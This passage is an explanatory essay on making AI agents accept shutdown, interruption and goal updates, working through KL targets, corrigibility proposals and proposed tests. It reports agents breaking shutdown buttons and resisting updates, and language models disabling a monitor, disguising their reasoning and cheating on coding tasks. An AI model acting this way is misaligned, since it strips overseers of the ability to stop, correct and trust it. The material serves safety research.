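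A designer could restore part of that motive by having the robot plan for a press at a fixed, assumed rate that its actions can't change. With an assumed rate of 5%, the score is 0.05·V_S + 0.95·V_C. To prevent news management, the robot has to work out V_S by supposing that somebody pushes the button, and V_C by supposing that the button does nothing. Cutting the wire then lowers the score by 0.05 × 6.9, or 0.35 nats, and so does building machines that ignore the button, as long as "off" includes them. Annoying the operators doesn't raise the score. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody seems to have tested it on an agent. Using pallets to keep people from reaching the button still doesn't lower the score, because the calculation assumes that the button gets pushed.

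Holtman claims to answer these objections for agents that maximise utility. He adds a safety layer to an arbitrary reward function and proves that the resulting agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements. It obeys a press of the shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes one, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. He also proves that it meets a sixth requirement of his own. According to Holtman, the agents develop an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which the plain correction does not give them.

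Holtman's proofs cover what he calls non-hostile universes, because something in a hostile universe may be strong enough to break the safety features. His simulated agent predicts its toy universe perfectly, so the simulations don't test what happens when an agent misjudges the effects of its actions. He also reports that his later work contains an agent that provably meets all the requirements but is still less correctable than people would want. His result is stronger than anything in the 2015 paper, but it shows only that an agent can meet a particular list of conditions, which may be incomplete.

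### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

All of these methods try to make the robot neutral about the button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead look for a reason why a robot would want people to be able to press it. In their game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

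Suppose the courier believes that a job is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and that the operator knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the courier waits, the operator allows the job when it is good and stops it when it is bad, for an expected value of 9. Breaking the switch would therefore lower the courier's expected score from 9 to 4.

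Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. In their calculations, the incentive to wait grows as the robot becomes less certain about the plan's value and shrinks as the expected value moves away from zero.

The result depends on the press carrying information. If the operator pressed at random, the courier would get only a fraction of 4 by waiting, and would do better to act. The result also depends on the operator's judgement. If the operator chooses wrongly in a fraction e of both good and bad cases, waiting is worth 9 − 14e, which beats acting only while e is below about 36%. But if a robot is certain that the job is worth +10, any chance of a mistaken press is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues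 don't always regard this as a fault. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* builds on this kind of game. In its version, the AI can block its own shutdown, cause it, or defer to a human who has the same choices. According to the paper, the standard shutdown problem leaves out the option to defer.

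A robot with a single fixed target is certain about its goal, so it has none of this incentive. Giving it several candidate targets, Q_1, Q_2 and so on, with weights w_1, w_2 that express how likely each is to be right, isn't enough by itself. The weighted average of the divergences is

Σ w_i·D(P‖Q_i) = D(P‖Q̄) − ln Z, with Q̄(x) = Π Q_i(x)^w_i / Z

where Π means that the factors are multiplied together. The robot behaves as if it were certain of the one target Q̄. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about rewards, where uncertainty has no effect on an agent that can't learn more. The robot has to treat a press as evidence about which target is right, and change the weights accordingly.

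Under this formula, Q̄ gives shutdown zero probability if any candidate with positive weight does, however small that weight is. Averaging the targets directly, Σ w_i·Q_i(x), avoids this because the average is zero only where every candidate with positive weight is zero.

Uncertainty helps only with mistakes that the robot considers possible. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" but leave it uncertain about what produces that satisfaction. The programmers expect to correct the agent by showing displeasure. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists when the programmers try to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. It can learn much about satisfaction from them, but it treats nothing they do as evidence that satisfaction was the wrong thing to maximise.

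## Interruption and modification

A shutdown ends the courier robot's errand, so one entry in the target can cover it. The robot carries on after an interruption, whose length may matter, and after a modification, which changes its behaviour. What happens next is part of the outcome, so a target with an entry for "interrupted" or "modified" can still give zero probability to everything that follows.

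### Short and long interruptions

Suppose an errand has 100 time steps left and the designer has set a floor of 0.01 on the target probability of "off". A per-step target sets the probabilities for each step independently of the step before. If the robot is certain to be off for the rest of the errand, each step adds ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, for a total of about 460. A trajectory target assigns a probability to each whole sequence of steps, so it can account for a robot staying off once it is off. Shutdown then adds 4.6 nats at the first step and nothing at the other 99.

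Active inference usually defines its target for a sequence of observations as a product of separate distributions, one for each step (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*). This makes planning easier, because the score of a plan becomes a sum over steps, but the target cannot express that a robot that is off now will probably be off a moment later. Fully probabilistic design can express this, because its target includes a desired probability for each next state given the current one.

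"Off stays off" contains a zero of its own, though, since it makes a restart impossible. If operators pause the robot and then switch it back on, the score is infinite. A robot with this target would try to prevent the pause or, failing that, make it permanent, perhaps by breaking its restart switch before powering down. The designer can avoid this by giving a restart some probability, such as 0.1 at each step. The next table gives the cost in nats of an interruption whose timing the robot knows. (Steps spent running add about 0.01 nats each under all three targets.)

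| Time off | Per-step target | Off stays off | Restart has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.6 | ∞ | 6.9 |
| 5 steps | 23 | ∞ | 7.3 |
| 20 steps | 92 | ∞ | 8.9 |
| All 100 steps | 460 | 4.6 | 15 |

The per-step target gives the smallest penalty of the three for a one-step pause, but its penalty grows in proportion to the length of the interruption. A robot that accepts a brief safety stop might therefore resist a long repair. The penalty also depends on how finely the software divides time. If the controller runs twice as fast, the same errand has 200 steps and the penalty for shutdown is 920 nats, even with the same floor. With a restart probability in the target, the penalty for a 20-step pause is only 2 nats larger than for a one-step pause.

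As with the courier that replans at every step, small probabilities add up over an errand. Under the "off stays off" target, a shutdown probability of 0.01 per step means the robot shuts off during 63% of errands. A designer who wants 5% needs about 0.0005 per step. With that setting, if the robot is certain to be shut down at a step it knows in advance, the KL divergence is about 7.6 nats. If the shutdown is equally certain but its timing is unpredictable, the divergence can be as low as 3.0 nats.

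### When operators take the controls

Some interruptions redirect the robot instead of stopping it. Suppose the target gives zero probability to the robot being in the staff car park, and an operator takes control and drives it through the car park to clear a fire lane. Adding an entry for "interrupted" to the target doesn't help, because the history still includes the robot being in the car park. The target has to give nonzero probability to whatever the operators may make the robot do after a takeover.

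*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* suggests avoiding this by treating an intervention as the end of a run. People then choose the next action, and a new run begins. In a KL target, an interruption would then need only one entry, however long it lasted and wherever the operators steered. But the robot would have no reason to prepare for what comes next, for example by moving out of a doorway before it hands over control.

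The same paper acknowledges that its definition of not resisting shutdown allows an agent to resist for a while, as long as it shuts down later. This is a serious problem for interruptions, because an emergency stop is useless if it takes effect after the collision it was meant to prevent. The target distribution should therefore list "asked to stop, still running one step later" and "stopped at once" as separate outcomes.

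The robot also has to cope when it gets control back. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains drones for this. The probability of an interruption in each training episode rises steadily, so the drone learns ordinary flight first. During an interruption, the drone's network keeps proposing actions and updating its memory while a supervisor controls the aircraft. This helps the drone resume its work competently, but whether it has a reason to avoid the override is a separate question.

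### Safely interruptible agents

The best-known work on interrupting agents that learn from rewards is about that incentive. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, even though the operators still consider the outdoor job more important.

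"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, not as an event in its environment. After a button press, an interruption policy such as "stop moving" takes over with a probability that rises towards one as the agent learns. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite these interruptions, its own policy becomes as good in the long run as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

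Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning estimates values as if the best available action will follow, so it learns the same values even if an operator forces a different action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action actually taken next, so forced actions lower its estimates for the situations in which people interrupt it.

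In the paper's counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by moving back and forth between that place and a second one, where an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. With future rewards discounted by half at each step, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that learns these values avoids the second place. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

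Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the property, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly. Policy gradient is a common method of this type. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, classes it as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

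The results for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. They also hold only in the limit. To keep exploring, the agent must ignore some button presses while it learns. The idealised agent in the proof still ignores about 7% of them after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop.

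*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that any policy can be made interruptible, in the sense that people can override the agent, but that doing so may change what a group of agents learns. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, Orseau and Armstrong study when switching an agent off leaves its learning undisturbed, whereas the off-switch game is used to study when an agent does best by letting people switch it off.

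A KL agent that predicts its own interruptions is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning, because its outcome distribution includes them. The designer could imitate Q-learning by having the agent predict outcomes as if nobody will interrupt it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance" and notes that Q-learning also ignores possible future changes to its software. An agent designed this way takes no precautions against interruption, like the courier that assumes its button has no effect.

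Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause at two o'clock every night. People would want the agent to prepare its work for the pause, and Orseau and Armstrong suspect that this needs a completely different solution. A KL target can handle the simple case by giving "paused" a probability close to one during that hour. The courier can then plan its deliveries around a pause that it expects and wants.

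### Judging a successor by the present target

The courier acts on a new target after a modification, but until then it can use only its present target to judge what its successor will do.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent by how they evaluate changes to their own policy or utility function.

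| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Behaviour expected after a change | Attitude to modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future goal | Old or new | Seeks an easier goal |
| Ignorant | The present goal | Old | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present goal | New | Resists it |

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement and then no longer needs to win any games. A realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its future self would play worse. A hedonistic KL agent could just as easily replace its target with whatever it already predicts, which would make its divergence zero.

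A KL agent is realistic, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, if it correctly predicts its successor's behaviour and keeps scoring that behaviour against the present target. They prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. They also comment that it will resist if its designers try to correct a badly specified goal. The theorem does not cover this resistance, because their model includes only changes that the agent makes itself, but a KL target shows how the resistance arises.

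Suppose the operators want to move the courier from the north district to the south. The designer allowed for modification by giving "modified" 5% of the target probability, but reused the old probabilities within that branch: 0.9 for a delivery in the north, 0.1 for no delivery and 0 for a delivery in the south. By the chain rule, the divergence includes p·V_M, where p is now the probability of modification and V_M is the divergence of the successor's outcomes from the target for that branch. The successor will deliver in the south, so V_M is infinite, and so is the score of any policy that leaves a chance of reassignment.

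The courier would accept a smaller change more easily. If an update made it drive so slowly that it delivered only half its parcels in the north, V_M would be 0.51 nats. So the robot might let engineers adjust its speed for months, then block the first update that gives it a different job, and testing it on minor updates wouldn't reveal the problem.

An indifference correction can't fix this target either. The correction adds V_C − V_M to the loss of the modified branch, and if V_M is infinite, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The designer first has to give nonzero probability to everything the successor may do.

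### What to expect of the successor

A designer who doesn't know what the successor will do can spread the modified branch's probability evenly over all the listed outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes, V_M is then ln 1000 minus the entropy of the successor's outcomes. It is therefore at most 6.9 nats, so the robot no longer has an unlimited reason to prevent modification.

But this target offers almost no protection against a bad successor. A successor certain to deliver the parcel and one certain to hit a pedestrian both score 6.9. A good courier with a nine-to-one split between two outcomes scores 6.6, while a successor so erratic that all 1,000 outcomes are equally likely scores zero, so the robot would choose to become erratic rather than reliable.

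Spreading the target's probability evenly over outcomes can also cancel the penalty for refusing an update. Suppose the operators have already requested the modification, and the target allows for one failed update in 1,000. Refusing then carries a penalty of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. If the successor's behaviour is perfectly predictable, accepting carries the same penalty when there are 1,000 outcomes on the list. With 10,000 outcomes, the penalty for accepting rises to 9.2 nats and the robot refuses. The allowance for failure should therefore be well below one divided by the number of outcomes.

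The designer can instead set the target for the modified branch equal to the successor's predicted outcomes, so that V_M is zero. If the software recalculates this target for every proposed update, the successor's expected behavior never gives the robot a reason to resist. However, this also removes all protection against harmful modifications. If a thief reprograms the courier robot to take parcels to his van, its score for the modified branch is still perfect. The robot also has some reason to seek modification on days when deliveries are going badly, and if "modified" includes changes it makes itself, it can behave like the hedonistic chess player.

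If the designer writes down the predicted outcomes once and keeps them fixed, the robot has some protection against unexpected updates. But an outcome missing from the prediction makes the score infinite again. A mixture avoids this. If 99% of the branch's probability follows the prediction and 1% is spread evenly over the 1,000 outcomes, an update that works as expected adds about 0.01 nats to the score, and no update can add more than ln(100,000), or about 11.5 nats.

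The designer may want to give accidents a lower probability than the mixture does. If the target probability of a collision is one in a million, a successor with a 1% chance of a collision adds about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. A target probability of zero would express stronger disapproval, but the robot would resist every update, however safe, unless it was certain that its successor would never hit anyone.

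### The corrigibility transformation

A designer can change how an agent uses its existing goal instead of adding modification to that goal. The corrigibility transformation, which Rubi Hudson proposed in *Corrigibility Transformation* and revised in August 2026, does this for rewards. It turns a goal into one that accepts updates sent through channels the designers have approved.

The construction first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. Every action then comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them. An agent that wants to keep its goal no longer has a reason to put effort into disabling a button or deceiving people, because it can refuse the update instead.

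The designer then replaces the goal. For each action a, the agent estimates V_refuse(a), the total reward it would expect under the original goal if it took that action and refused updates. Its new reward is

R(a) = V_refuse(a) + δ if it accepts updates, or V_refuse(a) if it refuses

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing the action but before carrying it out. The best choice is therefore the action that would have been best with refusal, in the version that accepts.

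Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, and that until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it did before. The new goal also lets people override an action partway through. The proofs assume that the original goal places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The performance result also assumes that an action's effects, apart from the chance of an update, don't depend on the agent's goal. If the agent loses nothing by blocking updates, the transformation doesn't discourage it from doing so, so the designers need to make interference at least slightly worse for the agent.

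An extension penalizes the agent for creating other agents that lack this property, but it assumes that the designers know which actions would create them. Holtman's agent, which has an incentive to protect its own safety layer, doesn't need the designers to identify those actions.

Hudson tested the transformation in two grid environments. In the first, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown request 90% of the time, unless the agent first pressed a button to disable the tile. Over 64 training runs, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 92% of the final tests and never pressed the button. Agents with ordinary training, or with an added reward for shutting down, accepted it in less than 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the disabling button in 80% of tests, just as the courier that always obeys its button breaks the button if it can.

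The second environment tested goal changes. Agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that replaced their policy with one that collected only ripe fruit. In a version with plenty of fruit, ordinary agents refused about 95% of the updates, while the transformed agents refused none. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well, but it sometimes led agents to pass up ripe fruit to get updated.

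A third experiment gave language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the prompt mentioned that they could. Giving them the transformed goal in the prompt reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated on 92% of tasks, so accepting correction didn't make them pursue a better goal. The experiment shows that models can follow this kind of goal when a prompt describes it, but training them on the goal would give stronger evidence.

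### A KL version

Nobody seems to have published a KL version of the transformation, but the basic idea still applies. The robot can compute the divergence each policy would reach if it refused every shutdown and update, choose the policy with the lowest divergence, and still accept shutdowns and updates when they happen.

This would work for the courier even with the original target, which gives shutdown zero probability. If the courier refused every shutdown and its interrupted errands then had the same results as the others, Leave would score about 0.0002 and Disable 0.51. The courier would therefore leave the button alone and stop when someone pressed it. The missing south district would no longer matter, because the calculation would not include the successor's deliveries.

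The calculation has to assume that refusal always works, though. If the courier thinks that refusing might fail once in a million presses, shutdown has a positive probability again and Leave scores infinity. The designer can either have the robot make that assumption or give shutdown a small minimum probability in the target distribution. Thefts and other outcomes unrelated to updates still need their own probabilities.

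The entropy term causes another difficulty. A reward maximiser accepts updates whenever δ is positive, however small, but a KL agent that also tries to match a target for its own actions may choose at random. If that target treats accepting and refusing equally, an agent with a bonus of one nat for accepting still refuses 27% of the time. Reducing this to one in a million would take a bonus of about 14 nats. It is simpler to give refusal zero probability in that target. This is safe because the agent fully controls the choice and can always accept.

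Applying the bonus to the single best action avoids the randomness, but it can turn a matcher into a maximiser, like the greenhouse controller that keeps the soil damp every night. In fully probabilistic design, the agent can still choose ordinary actions at random because the method gives each action a penalty for everything that follows. A target over final outcomes alone doesn't generally provide such penalties, since the value of damp soil tonight depends on how often the controller chooses it overall.

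The designer also can't combine the transformation with a planned share for "modified" and still rely on Hudson's proof. If the target sets modification at 5% of errands, a change of goal has value for its own sake, which the proof rules out. Because the transformed robot plans as if it will refuse every update, it has no reason to check whether an update is faulty, so the people who control the approved channels have to do that.

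## Testing a target before use

Whether a target is safe can depend on numbers its designer never looked at, such as a probability floor in a software library or the press rate on a bad day. The designer can catch many of these problems before the robot runs, using only the robot's planner, its predictions and the target. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort, and it is best to fix any failure before moving on to the next.

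### List what can happen

The test starts from the agent's model because the target may omit outcomes that matter. For each outcome the model can reach, the tester lists the highest and lowest probability that any available policy gives it, along with the penalty, −ln Q. For the courier, the highest probability of shutdown is 0.05 and the lowest is zero, and the penalty under the original target is infinite.

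If the target assigns zero probability to an outcome that some policy produces with probability above zero, that policy's penalty is infinite. This is a failure unless the designer meant the zero as a ban. Even then, at least one policy must give that outcome a probability of exactly zero, or every policy gets the same infinite penalty.

The model may have gaps too, so the tester should ask operators how they would stop the robot in practice. They might pull out the battery or lift the robot off the floor. If any of these methods fits no outcome on the list, the target fails, even if every score is finite today, because a later model update could add the missing outcome.

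The last test is to shuffle the list of policies and plan again. If a planner that doesn't randomise makes a different choice, some scores are tied or the software is mishandling a zero.

### Take the button away from the planner

A target can be tested by running the planner once as normal and once with every action on the button forbidden, then comparing the press probabilities. With a floor of 10^−9, the courier breaks its button in the normal run, so the press probability is zero. With those actions forbidden, it picks Leave and the probability is 5%, so the target fails the test. A higher press probability in the normal run is also a failure, because it means the robot is provoking presses.

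Deciding which actions to forbid can be hard. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people prefer. An agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. Careful driving, for example, lowers the courier's press probability, but nobody would want to forbid it. The tester may also overlook an action, such as using the pallets, in which case the robot can use them in both runs and the gap disappears.

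*Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through approved channels. This definition suggests a version of the test that needs no list of forbidden actions. The tester can leave all actions available and instead change the planner's model so that a press has no effect on the robot. If the planner then chooses differently, the prospect of a press was affecting its choice.

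This version catches the pallets, but it also flags good behaviour. A robot that avoids stopping on a railway line in case somebody presses the button will behave differently from one that expects presses to do nothing, so someone has to judge whether each difference is a precaution or an evasion.

### Put a price on interference

The next test measures how much work the robot would sacrifice to change the probability of a press. The tester makes interference increasingly damaging to deliveries and records the lowest delivery rate at which the robot still interferes. This rate includes only uninterrupted errands, because otherwise the presses themselves would count as lost work. By Thornley's standard of neutrality, the robot fails if it sacrifices any work to change that probability.

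Testers should repeat the measurement for every floor under consideration, for press rates well above the expected one, and for a fault that the operators have found but the courier can't detect. If the courier leaves the button alone, it delivers on 89% of uninterrupted errands. Each entry below is the lowest delivery rate it would accept to prevent every press.

| Target | 1% presses | 5% presses | 20% presses | Fault, 90% presses |
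|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Floor of 10^−6 | 76% | 51% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Floor of 10^−3 | 85% | 71% | 35% | 0% |
| Planned share of 5% | No drop | No drop | 75% | 0% |
| Conditional target, assumed press rate of 5% | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop |

A tester who tried only the 1% press rate might accept the floor of 10^−3, which lowers deliveries by four percentage points at that rate. The planned share looks perfect at press rates of 1% and 5% but fails completely when the fault is present.

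The planned share also has a problem at 1% that the table doesn't show. The robot would let its delivery rate fall to about 82% to raise presses to 5%, so the tester has to work out how much delivery the robot would give up to provoke presses as well as to prevent them.

The conditional target in the last row passes every test, although the robot could still leave pallets in front of the button if it incurs no penalty for doing so.

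### Press the button

In the next test, the tester presses the button during an errand and the robot makes a new plan with the same target. The robot fails if it keeps running after it could have stopped safely, or if it obeys only some of the time. A robot with a 5% planned share fails this test even if it passed every earlier test at a 5% press rate.

It helps to press the shutdown button at several points in the errand, because whether the robot stops may depend on how much work is left. Language models show this kind of variation. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests at ten positions in recordings of AI agents at work. On one set of coding tasks, the share of requests that DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to obey rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end. On a different set, the share for Qwen 3.8 27B fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

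The tester should also simulate a switch that sometimes fails, to catch a target that gives "pressed, still running" zero probability.

The next test should have someone without authority try to stop the robot, because a robot that stops for everyone can look very obedient if the tester sends only genuine requests. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working, and gave the models no way to check who had sent the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen never wrongly stopped, but it ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on those tasks in the same unverified setting.

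Hudson's gridworld has two kinds of shutdown signal, only one of which comes from an approved channel. The agent should disable the unapproved signal and leave the approved one alone. A target can express this distinction if it lists authorised and unauthorised presses as separate outcomes.

### Change the goal

The last test is to tell the robot about a coming update that leads to outcomes the old target doesn't include. For the courier, this could be the move to the south district. The planner then runs before the update takes effect. The target fails if every policy that allows the update gets an infinite score, or if the robot does more to avoid or bring about the update than a robot that expects none.

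Hudson's fruit-picking grid would be a convenient place to try this. Hudson uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each agent's behaviour with that of an agent trained without updates. To adapt the grid to a KL agent, the tester could write an old target that gives zero probability to a basket of only ripe fruit, which is what the updated agent would collect.

The replacement target has to go through all the same tests. An engineer who writes it in a hurry to fix a delivery problem may leave out shutdown again, in which case the robot would accept this update but resist the next one.

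### Experiments with KL targets

A repeated search in October 2026 found no published experiment that combines a KL target with a shutdown button. The closest study of KL targets is *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, published by Torresan and colleagues in December 2025. Their agents had to get from the top left corner of a 3×3 grid to the bottom right in episodes of five steps, without knowing in advance where each action would take them. A "hard" target put nearly all its probability on one tile and values close to zero on the rest, while a "soft" target spread the probability according to distance from the goal. Some agents also had a separate target for each step, which marked out a route.

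The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes. With a hard target for each step, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward. Without intermediate targets, agents reached it less reliably, a reported 15% of the time with soft targets and 14.2% with hard ones. These figures look like shares of time steps, since at least 60% of the agents reached the goal in most episodes. The shortest route takes four moves, so an agent can be on the goal for only one step in five. If the figures are shares of time steps, the agents succeeded in roughly 75% and 71% of episodes.

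The experiment shows that near-zero probabilities don't stop an agent from learning a simple task. It provides little evidence about shutdown, because nothing in the grid could switch the agents off.

Testers can be misled because the agents without intermediate targets sometimes gave better scores to routes they had rarely tried than to routes that reached the goal. Suppose the target at every step gives the goal tile 0.992 and each of the other eight tiles 0.001. A step adds 6.9 nats if the agent is certain it will be on a particular non-goal tile, but only 3.9 if it can't predict its position at all. Over four steps, a known route that reaches the goal on the last step scores 20.7, while a completely unpredictable route gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 15.8.

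Tampering with a button could also look attractive just because the robot has never tried it. The tester should measure the incentive after the robot has learned in simulation what its button actions do, and again with an inexperienced robot if people will deploy one.

A test should also check what the robot does, not only which policy scores best. Torresan and colleagues' agents pick each action by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it. This often kept them from taking a bad route that ranked first. With a button, the same method could lead the robot to block the button even when Leave ranks first, because many lower-ranked policies might together favour blocking it.

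A small change to this grid would give a first test of a KL target with shutdown. Four of the six shortest routes pass through the centre tile. If entering that tile gave the agent a 5% chance of being shut off for the rest of the episode, the experimenter could see whether it switched to the two routes around the edge. The experimenter could then lengthen those two routes to measure how many extra steps the agent would take to avoid the centre.

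### Experiments with shutdown buttons

In the gridworlds for training agents to be neutral about when they shut down, the agents learn from rewards and can press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers measure an agent's neutrality by the entropy of its run lengths, and its usefulness by the coins it collects as a fraction of the most it could collect in a run of the same length. With two run lengths, both scores range from 0 to 1.

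Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with an ordinary reward for coins and ten with their neutrality reward, which favours varying the run length. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs in a single grid. In an April 2026 version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. They also fine-tuned a language model on written versions of the task.

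| Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, one grid | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Neutrality reward, one grid | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Neutrality reward, PPO, new grids | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neutrality reward, A2C, new grids | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Neutrality reward, language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

On the new grids, the neutral agents were also 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than agents with the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

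Usefulness would carry over well to a KL agent, since it separates the quality of the work from the length of the run. Neutrality would need changing because it measures entropy, and a courier that meets its planned share of 5% exactly scores only 0.29 bits. A tester should instead measure how far the press rate is from the share the designer chose.

Thornley and colleagues also varied the value of a run length. One coin always had a value of 1, and the other ranged from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value between 0.1 and 10, so the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time. This is close to varying how much reward an agent loses by shutting down, but the agents, rather than an operator, decided when each run ended. The button always worked, and the researchers leave buttons that sometimes fail to future work.

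In a more realistic test of shutdown requests, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) saw some language models interfere with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Davaripour (2026) describes the study in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. Nobody had given those models a target distribution, so their behaviour can't show what a zero probability in one would do.
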